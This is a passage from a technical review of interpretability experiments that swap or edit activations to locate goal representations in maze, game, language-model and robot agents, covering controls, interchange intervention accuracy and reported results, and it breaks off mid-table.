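A learned alignment can fit chance features of its training pairs, so it needs a test on new ones. Geiger and colleagues report IIA on the training pairs in their main results, but they also track it on unseen pairs. Wu and colleagues trained a rotation on 20,000 examples, used a small separate set to choose its best version, and tested it on another 1,000. They also changed the task by taking a rotation trained with a price range of $5.49 to $8.49 and applying it unchanged to a range of $2.51 to $5.51. Its IIA was 0.94 on the original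 range and 0.95 on the new one.

The experimenter should hold out both wall layouts and goal squares when training the alignment. If the swap still works on these, the alignment doesn't depend on particular mazes and carries location in general rather than only a set of familiar squares. A rotation of the whole layer could score perfectly on the training squares and fail on all others. A shared rotation should extend to new squares automatically, so a failure there would count against the assumption that the network represents the goal the same way everywhere. Because neighbouring squares can share a map cell, it is better to hold out a whole region of the maze than scattered squares.

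Both teams also trained each alignment three times and reported the best run. Picking the best of several runs, layers and values of *k* raises the score even if the differences between them are due to chance. The experimenter should make these choices on one set of pairs and calculate the final IIA on another.

### Random subspaces and arbitrary labels

The next control is to swap a random subspace with the same number of dimensions, as Wu and colleagues did in Alpaca. In a layer as large as the maze network's, this control may be too easy to beat. A random 256-dimensional subspace contains, on average, only about 0.8% (256/32,768) of the squared difference between the base's and the source's activations. Swapping it barely changes the activations, so its score will be close to the no-effect baseline. A learned subspace could score higher partly because swapping it changes the activations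 more. The experimenter should also test random subspaces whose swaps change the activations by a similar amount, for example by drawing them from the directions in which the activations vary most.

Mini and colleagues ran a version of this control with 11 randomly selected channels. Swapping these changed the action probabilities less than swapping the chosen channels, even when the cheese was on the same square in both mazes. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that their selection may have favoured channels that strongly influence the action in general.

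A random subspace also gets no training, so it doesn't show how much a search could achieve by chance. *CausalGym* (2024), a benchmark of causal methods on grammar tasks, addresses this by training DAS a second time on the same groups of examples, with the expected words replaced by the arbitrary words "dog" and "give". The gap between the real score and this control score is called selectivity. In the maze, the experimenter could relabel the predicted actions so that "left" becomes "up", "up" becomes "right", and so on, then train a new rotation on the new labels. If DAS can make the network's outputs match these labels nearly as well as the real ones, its success with the real labels is weak evidence of a goal variable.

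### An untrained network

The experimenter can also run the entire search on a network with random parameters, which has never learned to find cheese. Geiger and colleagues did this with random versions of their object-comparison network, whose input has 16 numbers. DAS couldn't raise the IIA above chance in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input, because a large random layer contains many accidental patterns that the search can select.

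Wu and colleagues tried Boundless DAS on an untrained language model with the same architecture as Alpaca. IIA ranged from 0% to 69%, depending on the location, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 66%. The alignment scored 0% on all their tests with altered prompts and on a second untrained network with different random parameters. Without these comparisons, an experimenter might have reported the 69% as a finding.

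An untrained maze network is a good control because it probably carries some trace of the cheese's location, but its later layers haven't learned to turn that trace into a route. Convolution preserves the layout of the image, so even random filters are likely to leave the trace at the right place in the feature map, where a probe could find it. If distributed alignment search (DAS) reaches a similar interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on the trained and untrained networks, the score reflects the search and not anything the network learned. The comparison has to include episodes in which the agent misses the cheese, because an untrained agent would rarely reach it and few pairs would remain if the misses were excluded.

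## What have swaps and edits shown in maze and game agents?

Mini and colleagues ran the experiment closest to a goal swap in a reinforcement-learning policy, using the maze network. When they replaced the activations of the 11 cheese channels with those from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse often chose a different direction at the fork. They counted how often its choice changed, but not how often the new choice matched an agent model's prediction. Two later projects looked for goals in agents that play more complicated games, and what they found doesn't look much like a stored cheese location.

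### Finding the cheese channels

Mini and colleagues recorded the activations halfway through the network for a maze with cheese and for the same maze without it, then examined the channels that differed. Channel 55 was positive at the cheese's location and negative elsewhere. Their online account reports that setting the whole channel to zero made the mouse slightly but reliably less drawn to the cheese and did not otherwise change its behaviour.

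The negative values vary from maze to maze, so they might carry information about walls. They can affect the action only through a shortcut connection, because the next block of layers starts by replacing negative numbers with zero. Mini and colleagues also filled channel 55 with one typical negative value and added a single positive peak. This steered the mouse about as well as adding the peak to the original map, so the peak seems to account for most of the steering.

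### Why 40% is not an IIA

Mini and colleagues ran their main test at the decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner split. Across 200 mazes, swapping in the 11 channels' activations from another maze changed the most probable action in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in that maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. If each maze supplied one swap of each kind, the margins of error are about 7 and 4 percentage points, so chance doesn't plausibly explain the gap.

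The 40% measures how often the mouse's action changed, whereas interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measures how often the agent model predicted the action correctly. A decision square usually has three exits, which lead towards the cheese, towards the corner, and back the way the mouse came. If the source's cheese lies down the same branch as the base's cheese, the agent model predicts no change, so the prediction is correct when the mouse's action stays the same. If the source's cheese lies behind the mouse and the mouse turns towards the corner, its action has changed but the prediction is wrong.

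If the agent model predicts a change in 40% of the pairs, the published figure is compatible with both an IIA of 1.00 and an IIA of 0.20. The IIA is 1.00 if the mouse changed its action in exactly those pairs, and always to the predicted one. It is 0.20, well below the no-effect baseline of 0.60, if the mouse changed its action only in the other pairs.

To convert it, one would need to check after each swap whether the most probable action is the first step from the decision square towards the source's cheese, and count how often that step differs from the mouse's original action. The code is public, so someone could compute both figures by rerunning the experiment. It would also help to put real cheese on the source's square and count how often that changes the action. A swap that changes the action in 40% of pairs could be reproducing nearly the whole effect if real cheese changes it in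 45%, but at most half the effect if real cheese changes it in 80%.

The example mazes suggest what such a count would find. The mouse behaved as if the cheese were at the source's cheese location when that location was close to the top-right corner, but ignored it when it was far from the corner. In a larger set of examples, Mini and colleagues swapped in channels from mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, and the mouse usually went to the top right instead. Runs in which the mouse didn't head for the source's cheese location are failures for the model in which it always heads for the cheese. The model with a switch can explain them, because the mouse also tends to ignore real cheese that is far from the top-right corner. The same swaps could therefore have a low IIA under the first model and a high one under the second.

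### How much else the channels carry

In a second experiment, Mini and colleagues measured the average shift in action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes, both for the cheese channels and for their random-channel control:

| Channels swapped | Cheese on the same square | Cheese on any square |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

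Moving the cheese changes the effect of swapping the cheese channels but not the others, as the hypothesis predicts. But swapping the cheese channels produces about 70% of the shift (0.88 out of 1.26) even when the cheese hasn't moved. Mini and colleagues thought the cheese's position had a weaker effect than it should if the channels carried only that information, though possible bias in how they chose the channels may partly explain this. A comparison of single channels supports that explanation. Swapping channel 55 shifted the probabilities by 0.18% with the cheese on the same square and 0.31% with it elsewhere, while swapping the randomly chosen channel 52 shifted them by 0.06% in both cases.

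These averages are hard to interpret because they include many squares where little can change. A full-size maze has 337 open squares and at most one decision square, so a complete reversal at the decision square would add only 0.3 percentage points to the average. Mini and colleagues note that many tiny shifts and a few large ones can produce the same average.

The right-hand column may have another problem. In the paper's list of steps, each channel gets its own source maze. If the code followed that list, the 11 channels could have marked 11 different squares, which would scramble the cheese's location instead of moving it. The 40% figure doesn't have this problem, since the paper describes taking all the replacement activations from a single maze.

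### Writing in a goal by hand

Mini and colleagues also picked a square in the maze and set the single matching activation in channel 55, one of the cheese channels, to +5.5. The mouse often walked to the chosen region and ignored the real cheese. The mouse was easier to steer towards the upper right than elsewhere, and sometimes the edit had no effect.

The experimenter sets the new value in this edit instead of copying it from a source episode, so the edit is not an interchange intervention. It can't accidentally bring in the source's walls or mouse position, but it may create a state that no real maze produces. Mini and colleagues chose the value +5.5 because it worked well on one particular maze.

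To compare edits, they scored each target square by how readily the network takes the direct path to it. The score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the *n* correct steps:

```
path score = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n)
```

On 13×13 mazes, editing channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647 over all open squares. Editing all 11 channels, by setting one activation in each to +1.0, gave 0.695. These runs used mazes with the cheese removed, so the edits did not compete with real cheese.

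A score of 0.695 doesn't mean that the mouse reaches the target 69.5% of the time. Suppose a path has nine corridor steps that the mouse takes with probability 0.95 and one fork where it takes the correct branch with probability 0.05. The mouse takes the wrong branch 19 times out of 20, but the score is 0.71, higher than both averages, because the corridor steps outweigh the only decision that matters. The scores are still useful for ranking interventions on the same mazes, but a score at the decision square alone would be more informative about the goal.

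In that ranking, putting real cheese on the target square worked better than every edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has ways of tracking the cheese besides the 11 channels. This is plausible, because editing more channels worked better than editing one channel by a larger amount, so the information seems to be spread out. But a crude edit could also fall short because one large activation poorly imitates what the network produces when cheese is present.

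A swap could distinguish these explanations. The experimenter would take the values of the 11 channels from a source run with the same walls and mouse position, but with the cheese on the target square. The swapped run would then differ from the source run only in the other 117 channels. If the mouse still went to the target less often than in the source run, the missing information would have to be in those 117 channels.

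The 11 channels do not all affect the mouse in the same way. Editing channel 88 has much the same effect as editing channel 55, but channel 42 influences the mouse only in certain parts of the maze. Treating all 11 as a single goal variable may therefore combine signals that later layers use differently.

The edits also work less well for targets far from the route between the mouse's starting square and the top-right corner. The average score falls from about 0.9 for squares on that route to below 0.3 for squares 25 steps away from it, though it remains higher than the unedited network's score at every distance. This decline departs from the agent model, in which route-finding works equally well for any goal square. Either the later layers don't handle remote goals well, or the network's tendency to head for the corner outweighs the edit.

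### Subtracting the cheese

Another experiment used all 128 channels. Mini and colleagues put the mouse on its starting square and took the difference between the activations with and without cheese. They called this the cheese vector and subtracted it at every later position in the same maze. On the starting square, the result is true by arithmetic:

```
with cheese − (with cheese − without cheese) = without cheese
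```

When the mouse is elsewhere, the sum no longer cancels, because the activations also depend on the mouse's position. Across 100 mazes, subtracting the vector made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square. Adding random numbers of a similar size made the policy incoherent, so the vector's effect was more specific than general damage.

Adding the cheese vector did almost nothing, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. A vector that represented a desire for cheese would be expected to strengthen the mouse's pursuit when added, and to work wherever the cheese was. Peli Grietzer, a co-author, suggested that subtracting the vector hides the cheese at one place in the picture. Adding it would then have little effect, because the network already detects the cheese. With the vector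 subtracted, the mouse behaved exactly as if the cheese were gone in some mazes but took a different route in others, so hiding the cheese can't be the full explanation.

The result suggests that the vector encodes a perceived position rather than a pursued goal, a distinction a reader had raised about channel 55. This isn't conclusive, because the vector covers the whole layer and could include several signals.

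The network seems to have a separate signal for the top-right corner. Mini and colleagues altered mazes so that the mouse could get further into that corner, then computed a "corner vector" by subtracting the activations for the original mazes from those for the altered ones. Adding this vector drew the mouse to the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the mouse away. To their surprise, adding the corner vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects. This would be easier to explain if the network represented the pulls toward the cheese and the corner separately and combined them in later layers than if it stored a single destination.

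### From a place to a direction

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* examined the same network nearer its output. It compared two mazes that differ by a single wall. To reach the cheese, the mouse has to go up in one maze and right in the other. In the last convolutional layer, channel 121 was much more active when the correct move was up. Other channels corresponded to right, left or down. All these channels have high values only around the mouse, so they don't mark the cheese's square.

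The next test used decision squares where channel 121 was highly active, taken from 1,000 mazes with the cheese in its training region and 1,000 with it elsewhere. In the first group, the cheese was up in 99.5% of cases and the mouse almost always went up. In the second group, the mouse still went up in 95% of cases, although the cheese was up in only 39%. The later layers responded to the channel the same way in both groups, but in the second group its activity usually indicated the direction of the corner.

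To test whether channel 121 affects behaviour, the study set it to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, where a push upwards is usually unhelpful. The mouse found the cheese in 52% of these mazes, up from 40% before the edit. This is good evidence that the channel pushes the mouse up, but not that the layer represents a goal location. A swap at that layer would copy the source's direction of travel.

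The study proposes that many components of the network each push for an action, some towards the cheese and some towards the corner, and that the last layers add up these pushes. If so, the network might never compute a single destination. The agent model with a switch could still predict the mouse's moves, but no activations would correspond to its goal location. The network would only have a cheese location and a corner signal that compete. Swapping the cheese channels would change the action in some mazes whether or not the network computes a destination. To distinguish the two accounts, an experimenter has to look for activations that represent the corner when the mouse is going there and the cheese's square when it is going for the cheese. Nobody appears to have found any in this network.

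### An agent with four targets

The maze game is part of Procgen, a collection of procedurally generated games. In Heist, another Procgen game, the agent collects a blue, a green and a red key in that order, opens the matching locks, and reaches a gem. Researchers trained a smaller network on Heist, with five convolutional layers instead of 15, and reported in 2026 how it represents the target.

They first built a T-shaped maze and recorded activations along a single route, changing which of the four objects lay at the end. The same channels responded to all four objects, rather than one channel responding to the blue key and another to the green. Their activations rose and fell together along the route, with an average correlation of 0.96 in the third convolutional layer and 0.93 in the fourth, but the overall level of activation differed between objects.

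If a layer's overall activation level encodes the target, shifting it should change where the agent goes. The test used a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm, and added the same number to every activation in a layer. Without an edit, the agent went for the blue key first in 93% of trials. With 4.8 added in the fourth layer, it went for the green key in 94%.

Adding the same number everywhere gives the network no information about where the green key is. The researchers varied which arm each object was in, so the agent must still have used the picture to locate the key. The edit therefore seems to change which object the agent pursues, while the network still works out where that object is. In the agent model with a switch, this corresponds to changing the switch. The maze study moved the cheese's apparent location but found nothing that sets the choice of target as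 cleanly.

The researchers explain the effect by how activations change during ordinary play. Strongly negative activations cover the areas the agent still has to visit, and they rise towards zero as it collects each object. In one channel of the fourth layer, the average rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 near the end. Adding a positive number to the activations would therefore make the start of the game look like a later stage, when the green key is the next object to collect.

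This explanation doesn't work for the red key. Red comes after green, so it should need a larger positive offset, but the agent went for red most often at −5.8, in 52% of trials. In the second layer, the agent went for red most often at +0.30, in 75% of trials. The gem was hardest to select from the later layers and easiest from the first, where an offset sent the agent to it in up to 50% of trials. The researchers acknowledge that they can't predict which offset will select which object. This leaves no prediction to test, and a search over many offsets may find one that works for reasons unrelated to how the network normally chooses.

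A second edit gives stronger evidence. When the researchers zeroed the activations over three of the four arms, the agent went into the remaining arm in 100% of tests. The walls hadn't moved, so the agent could still have entered any arm. An unedited agent enters only one arm first, so it would match the predicted arm at most 25% of the time if each arm took a turn as the one left unedited. When the researchers shuffled the objects, the agent still avoided the zeroed arms, whatever was in them. Editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough, but leaving out just one of the 13 could lower the success rate by as much as 25%.

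These activations work more like a map of the places still worth visiting than like a single goal square. Zeroing part of the map removes places from consideration, and the agent goes to what remains. The agent went to the right arm, but this doesn't show that the map contains a destination, because the experimenter had eliminated every alternative.

The researchers also tried to redirect the agent by setting one channel at one position to a chosen value. They warn that most of the values that worked were well above the 99.9th percentile of the channel's normal activations, and that the offsets also put the network into unusual states. They trust the arm experiment more because it sets activations to zero, which is within the normal range. Even there, individually normal values may form an unusual combination. In ordinary play, an area's activations rise to zero once the agent has collected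 the object there, but in the edited maze the objects are still visible.

### An agent without a goal to find

Craftax, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, seems a better place to look for goals. The agent gathers wood and stone, makes tools, fights monsters and earns rewards for a long list of achievements, many of which require others first. In 2025, researchers trained a transformer with about 5 million parameters to play it, then tried to identify the agent's goal at a given moment.

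Linear probes on the agent's activations were trained to predict its next achievement, the next item it would gather, the next item it would craft, and the next square it would interact with. The last of these is the closest to a goal location. The probes were accurate, but so were probes that read only the raw observation. In this game, what the agent can see and what it is carrying usually make the next sensible step obvious, so a probe can predict the agent's next target without detecting any decision the agent has made.

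The researchers then tried to make the agent pursue something else by adding the probes' directions to its activations, but this didn't work. This is evidence against a goal variable in those directions, though the goal could still be encoded nonlinearly or elsewhere in the activations.

Editing the network's parameters was more successful. The researchers trained a copy of the agent for another 50 million steps with a different reward, such as one given only for killing cows or only for making torches, while penalising large changes to the parameters. They then copied the parameters that had changed most into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 parameters, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, was enough for the original agent to do as well on the new objective as the retrained one.

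The parameters for hunting zombies overlapped heavily with those for hunting skeletons, and retraining with other random environments changed many of the same parameters. When the researchers transplanted the parameter sets for two objectives at once, the agent usually pursued both.

Transplanting parameters supports a much weaker conclusion than swapping activations, because the new values come from extra training and the edited agent is a different network. The experiment shows that a small change is enough to give the agent a new objective, but the original agent may have had no variable that represented its objective. The researchers lean towards the view that the agent has reflexes tied to particular goals. Training on coal would then strengthen whatever already makes the agent mine nearby coal, and there would be no general goal variable that could be set to a different target.

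### How the three agents compare

The cheese channels are the best candidate for a location variable. Swapping them changes the mouse's choice much more often when the cheese has moved, and writing a peak into them by hand can send the mouse to a chosen region. But the evidence links them to where the network registers cheese, and the choice between cheese and corner seems to happen elsewhere. In Heist, the offsets change which object the agent pursues and the zeroed regions change where it goes, but neither edit specifies a new location. In Craftax, the researchers found no activations that set the target.

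Some of this difference may come from the games. The cheese was the only rewarded object in the maze game, so a network could dedicate channels to it. A Heist agent has to deal with four objects and reuses the same channels for all of them. An experimenter who finds channels that track one target in one game may therefore be wrong to look for such channels in another. But the methods also differ, and each project studied mainly one trained network, so it is too early to conclude that more complicated games lead to less explicit goals.

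In agents that play Sokoban, an internal plan can be easier to find than a goal. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* reports that editing an agent's representation of its planned moves changed its later behaviour in the expected way. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* places the maze study among works that identify representations without analysing the algorithm that uses them. The maze experiments show that the cheese channels influence the action, but they do not test whether the rest of the network combines those channels with the walls and the mouse's position by anything like the agent model's route-finding rule *f*.

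None of the three projects checked whether the action after a swap matched a causal model's prediction, as *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) does for robot policies. The Heist researchers had suitable pairs of runs in the T-shaped maze, differing only in the object at the end, but they compared the activations without swapping them. The cross-shaped maze would be better for testing location. One could take a base run with the blue key in the left arm and a source run with it in the upper arm, copy only the 13 channels that controlled which arms the agent avoided from the source into the base, and check whether the agent goes up. The source agent would have to start somewhere from which its own next step is not up, to rule out the possibility that the swap just copied its action.

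Swapping the goal would be harder in Craftax because the agent reads a buffer of past observations. A new goal swapped in at one step could conflict with what the buffer still contains about the old one. The experimenter would have to decide whether to replace the goal in the buffer too, which isn't an issue for a mouse with no memory.

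## What have goal swaps shown in language-model and robot agents?

The mouse's network processes one image at a time and retains nothing between steps. Language-model agents and most recent robot policies are transformers, which compute activations for each input token and can use them again at any later point. Overwriting a goal in one place may therefore leave copies of it elsewhere. In experiments so far, swapping a few activations has barely affected the action, and swapping enough to change it may have copied the source run's whole answer rather than just its goal.

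### What a language model encodes about a text grid

Arghal and colleagues studied GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open-weight language model. They gave it a grid as text, with one token (the unit of text a language model reads) for each square. The model then wrote some reasoning and picked one of four moves.

Before trying any swaps, the researchers probed the model's activations on the last three tokens of the prompt, just before the model starts reasoning, and on the three tokens that mark the end of the reasoning. Each probe received the activations and the coordinates of one square, and predicted whether that square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. On the activations from before reasoning, a probe with a hidden layer classified about 70% of squares correctly, while a linear probe stayed below 40%.

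The decoded map is coarse. The better probe recognised the goal's square 83–99% of the time, depending on grid size, but it also labelled nearby squares as the goal. When the researchers kept only the most probable square, it was on average less than two steps from the true one, even on a 15×15 grid. A conference poster by Arghal and colleagues reports that the share of exact hits, for the agent's square as well as the goal's, falls from at least 80% on 7×7 grids to at most 40% on 15×15 grids.

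After the model reasons, the accuracy of the map that a probe reads from its activations drops from 75% to 60%, while the accuracy of a probe for the next move rises from 41.5% to 66.5% (guessing would give 25%). An experimenter looking for a goal location should therefore start with activations from before the reasoning, because those from the end of it are more likely to carry a move that the model has already chosen.

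The decoded maps also account for some of the model's mistakes. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 58% would have been right if the agent and the goal had been where the probe placed them, as expected if the model navigates by a blurred internal map. Overall, though, the model's moves fit the decoded positions slightly less well than the real ones, with 82.5% optimal on the decoded grid and about 87% on the real one. Arghal and colleagues get a better fit by allowing several candidate positions for the agent and the goal, but some of the improvement is automatic because more moves count as optimal when more positions are allowed.

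### Moving the goal inside the language model

For the swaps, Arghal and colleagues used pairs of 7×7 grids that differ in the position of the goal or the agent, and replaced activations at four sites:

- all the tokens of the grid
- only the tokens of the squares that differ
- the end of the prompt, before the reasoning
- the end of the reasoning, before the answer

At each site they tried layers 7, 15 and 23 separately, then all layers together. They ran each pair of grids in both directions, so each grid served as both base and source. The action never changed in any of the 456 single-layer swaps. Since the old and new goals had no optimal move in common, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for these swaps would be zero.

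The number of independent tests is probably much smaller than 456. Testing four sites, three layers and two directions takes 24 runs per pair of grids, so 456 runs would correspond to 19 pairs, and the 144 control runs to six. With no successes in 19 pairs, the upper 95% confidence limit on the success rate is still about 15% of pairs.

Swapping all layers together always changed the action, but according to the paper's main text, this worked only at the grid tokens or at the token immediately before the action. Neither result shows that the model has a goal variable, because both may follow from how the model is built. The two prompts differ only in certain grid squares, so replacing every layer's activations at those squares is almost the same as typing the other grid into the prompt. Replacing every layer's activations at the token just before the action copies the source's answer, as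 overwriting a whole layer does in the maze network.

### How a goal can get round a single-layer swap

Arghal and colleagues conclude that no single layer they tested holds the information that selects the action, and that the model probably spreads it across layers. They don't trace how this information moves through the model. The following account is an inference from how transformers work.

In a transformer, each token has its own column of activations, which every layer updates. At each layer, a token can also read the activations of earlier tokens, but only those at that layer. Suppose an experimenter replaces the activations of all the grid tokens after layer 15 with those from the source run. Later tokens read the source's grid from layer 16 on, but they keep what they copied from the base's grid in the first 15 layers. The model then has information about two conflicting goals and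 may follow the original one.

A swap limited to the squares that differ can miss some information about the original goal, because the tokens of later squares in the grid may already encode its location by layer 15. After a swap at the end of the prompt or of the reasoning, the tokens that follow can still get the goal's location directly from the grid instead of from the altered activations.

Some of these swaps were very unlikely to work. GPT-OSS-20B has 24 layers, so layer 23 is the last if the count starts at 0 and the second to last if it starts at 1. If it is the last, no later layer can read the swapped grid tokens, so the swap cannot change the action.

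The model's written reasoning could also carry the goal to its answer. If the model has written that the goal is two squares below the agent, it can read the goal from that sentence even after a swap has removed it from the grid tokens. But the all-layer result limits how much this can explain. If the base's reasoning had stayed in place and determined the move by itself, swapping the grid tokens at every layer would have had no effect. So the model either used the grid again before answering or wrote new reasoning after the swap. In the second case, a single-layer swap could fail because the model reads the old goal from the grid tokens through the early layers and writes it down again.

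An experimenter could test these routes separately. They could swap the grid tokens over growing ranges of layers (1 to 7, then 1 to 15, and so on) and record which range first changes the action. They could also make the model answer without reasoning, or leave the activations alone and edit the written reasoning to name a different square.

### A robot arm that barely responds to its instruction

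OpenVLA, a robot policy, turns a camera image and a written instruction into seven numbers that set a robot arm's next movement. *STAGE* keeps the image the same and changes the object that the instruction names, for example from a black bowl to a ramekin. A linear probe on OpenVLA's activations identifies the named object without error. The probe is equally accurate when the network gets no image, so it may only be detecting the word.

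The action hardly depends on the named target. *STAGE* counts an action as changed if the difference is larger than 95% of those produced by rewording alone, so about 5% of examples would count as changed even if the target had no effect. When a new target was named, the action changed in 6.8% of 600 examples by this measure.

In the 100 examples chosen for the swap, the new instruction itself changed the action in only 8%, so a swap that exactly reproduced the network's response to that instruction would also have changed it in only 8%. Replacing the activations at layer 16 with those from the new instruction changed the action in 7% of examples and brought it closer to the action for the new target in 37%. The experiment therefore can't show whether the swap was made in the wrong place or the network makes little use of the target's name anywhere.

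Octo, another open robot policy, would be a better subject. By the same kind of measure, changing the target changed its action 42.7% of the time, so a successful swap would have a difference in action to transfer.

### A goal that stayed the same

*MANIPSCOPE* (Li, Li et al., 2026) found the same weakness in many robot policies. Each starting scene was replayed several times, with the instruction naming a different object each time. Ten policies chose the right object under every instruction in only 3.9% of 1,000 scenes, compared with 16% expected from picking objects at random. In 68% of scenes, they moved the same object whatever the instruction named. An agent built on the language model GPT-6 got every instruction right in 44 of 50 scenes, so the instructions were clear enough to follow.

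Li and colleagues then tried an internal swap in one of these policies, Motus, which predicts a short video of the future along with the robot's movements. The scene was a table with a red, a blue and a green block. The instruction named one block in the base run and another in the source run, with the same image, robot state and random noise. The movement component reads part of the predicted future through attention at 30 layers. At all of these layers, they replaced that part in the base run with its counterpart from the source run, to test whether the robot's movements would shift towards the block named in the source run.

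They scored the swap in two ways. The first is the size of the change in the commands to the arm's joints. The second, which they call donor-goal preference, is how much closer the planned movement comes to the source's block relative to the base's block. Suppose the source names blue and the base names red. If the swap brings the gripper 3 mm closer to blue and 1 mm closer to red, the preference rises by 2 mm. It also rises by 2 mm if the swap moves the gripper 1 mm away from blue and 3 mm away from red, so the preference can rise even when the arm moves away from the new target.

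| Edit | Change in joint commands | Shift in preference | 95% interval for the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instruction | 0.096 rad | 2.53 mm | 0.73 to 5.34 mm |
| Swap of the predicted future | 0.030 rad | 0.56 mm | −0.02 to 1.30 mm |
| Scrambled swap of matched size | 0.003 rad | 0.05 mm | −0.04 to 0.16 mm |

The swap changed the commands ten times as much as the scrambled swap did, so the content of the activations matters, not just the disturbance. But the shift in preference could be zero, and Li and colleagues conclude that they haven't established a transfer of the goal. They computed both scores from planned movements that the robot never carried out.

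The predicted videos suggest a reason for the weak result. Li and colleagues could tell which block the robot was approaching in 77 of 80 videos, and in all 77 the robot later touched that block first. In 46 of them it was the wrong block. The base and source videos clearly showed the robot approaching different blocks in only two comparisons, so it was nearly always heading for the same block in both runs, even though the instructions named different ones. If the goal location is where the robot is heading, most of these swaps replaced it with the same location, and the agent model predicts almost no shift. In the two comparisons where the videos differed, the preference moved 4.4 mm in the wrong direction, but two cases from one starting scene are too few to interpret.

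A source run with the red and blue blocks exchanged would move the goal more reliably than one with a different instruction. Exchanging the blocks changed Motus's first movements by 0.394 rad on average, about four times as much as changing the instruction did. The experimenter could also use π0.5, which followed both instructions in 29 of 40 pairs of runs, compared with 1 of 40 for Motus.

### Which way a robot turns after a bump

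*Knocked Off Course* (Zlotnikov, Alali and Ben-Shahar, 2026) studies three policies that steer a robot to follow a walking person in simulated buildings. It examines what happens when something suddenly turns the robot, as a bump would. The camera image then jumps sideways, which gives the policy evidence of which way the robot has turned, and the policy should turn it back.

To test whether the policies use this evidence, Zlotnikov and colleagues rendered each event a second time with the rotation reversed and every earlier frame unchanged. They ran a policy on both versions, then copied activations from the mirrored run into the original. For event *e*, let *D*ₑ be the change in the robot's turn caused by mirroring the input, and Δₑ the change caused by the swap. The swap's share of the effect is:

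```
M = Σ sign(Dₑ)·Δₑ / Σ |Dₑ|
```

For example, suppose mirroring moves the turn 10° to the left in one event and 6° to the right in another, while the swap moves it 8° to the left and 3° to the right. Then *M* is (8 + 3)/(10 + 6), or about 0.69. Changes in the wrong direction lower *M*, so it is a stricter measure than a count of changed actions.

The main swaps were made in the decision state, the activations from which the network produces its action. A linear probe could read the direction of the rotation from this state in two of the three policies, and from the planned turn in the third. Swapping the whole decision state at the last layer produced 73–100% of the effect in one set of buildings, although one policy, LightNav-0, dropped to 63% in another set. Swapping only the probe's direction in activation space produced less than 3% of the effect at any layer.

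The low figure is the main result, since the high one is mostly a check on the method: in two of the policies, the final decision state fully determines the turn. Zlotnikov and colleagues also ran the reverse test in one of these two, Uni-NaVid, by swapping the decision state while holding the decoded direction fixed, and the effect was the same as before. So the networks encode the direction of the rotation in a form that a probe can read, but choose the turn by other means. They may still use the rotation in a nonlinear form, which this test would miss.

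The decoded direction is the robot's own rotation, not a goal. But mirroring the rotation also changes where the person appears in the image, which is closer to a goal location. Image columns that contain the person carry at least 2.5 times as much of the effect, per column, as the others. Eight attention heads in late layers carry 60% of the effect in Uni-NaVid and 66% in another policy, OmTrackVLA. These heads would be a sensible place to look for a variable that represents the person's position. Because they come late in the network, they might instead carry the turn already selected. Distinguishing the two would require a control in which the goal stays the same but the correct turn differs.

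When the person is out of view, the policies behave less like agents with a stored goal location. After a sudden rotation that hid the person, their first turn was back towards the person in only 57–64% of cases, where chance is 50%. The policies found the person again within 20 steps in 34–60% of cases, compared with 87–98% for a simple controller that knew the direction of the rotation. Policies that kept the person's last position and corrected it for their own rotation should have done much better.

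Zlotnikov and colleagues later fine-tuned versions of Uni-NaVid, two of which write how the robot has moved and which side the person is on before choosing an action. Swapping "left" and "right" in these statements reversed the first turn in 68–84% of cases. The decoded direction still accounted for under 1% of the effect of mirroring. Text that a policy has just written can therefore control its action even when the activations a probe reads do not. This makes the reasoning route more plausible for GPT-OSS-20B, although Uni-NaVid was specially trained to produce these statements.

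### Why the middle layers may be the place to swap

How well a goal swap works may also depend on how much of the network comes after the edit. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, trained networks to predict the actions of expert agents that visit coloured places in a set order. One version of the task uses a grid and the other a simulated four-legged robot. The training data contain no labels for where an agent is heading, so a network has to infer the current subgoal from the agent's moves so far.

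On the grid, linear probes could decode the subgoal increasingly well up to the middle of the network, and nearly as well from there to the last layer. To test whether they could also set it, Kobayashi and colleagues added a small linear controller at one layer:

```
e ← e + U·e
```

Here *e* is the vector of activations at that layer, and each subgoal has its own matrix *U*. They trained only these matrices and kept the network's parameters fixed. Then they switched the controllers on one after another, in orders that had not been used to train either the network or the controllers. The score was the share of trials in which the agent visited every subgoal in the right order.

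In both versions, controllers near the middle of the network worked best. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the network uses several layers to turn a subgoal into a movement. If so, controllers near the end do worse because too few layers remain to work out a new route, even though the subgoal is still readable there. An experimenter who chose the layer by probe accuracy alone could easily pick one too late for a swap to work.

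A controller that works is fairly good evidence that the network can accept a subgoal from outside. The same matrix has to work with different arrangements of walls and colours, and a single linear step can't find routes, so the rest of the network must find them. But training could have found any edit that produces the right behaviour, even if the network doesn't normally represent its subgoal that way. The subgoals are also colours rather than squares, so a controller, like the offsets in Heist, seems to set what the agent looks for, and the network still has to locate it.

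These experiments could become goal swaps if the activations came from a second episode with the same layout, in which the agent was heading for a different colour. The experimenter would copy the mid-depth activations at each step, because the network could otherwise infer the old subgoal again from the agent's earlier moves.

The measures in these studies differ in how closely they test a prediction:

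| Agent | Replacement | Measure | Result | Predicted action or only a change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B (Arghal and colleagues) | One layer, at four sites | Whether the action changes | 0 of 456 runs | Only a change, but no change also means no match |
| GPT-OSS-20B (Arghal and colleagues) | All layers together | Whether the action changes | Always, at the grid tokens or just before the action | Only a change |
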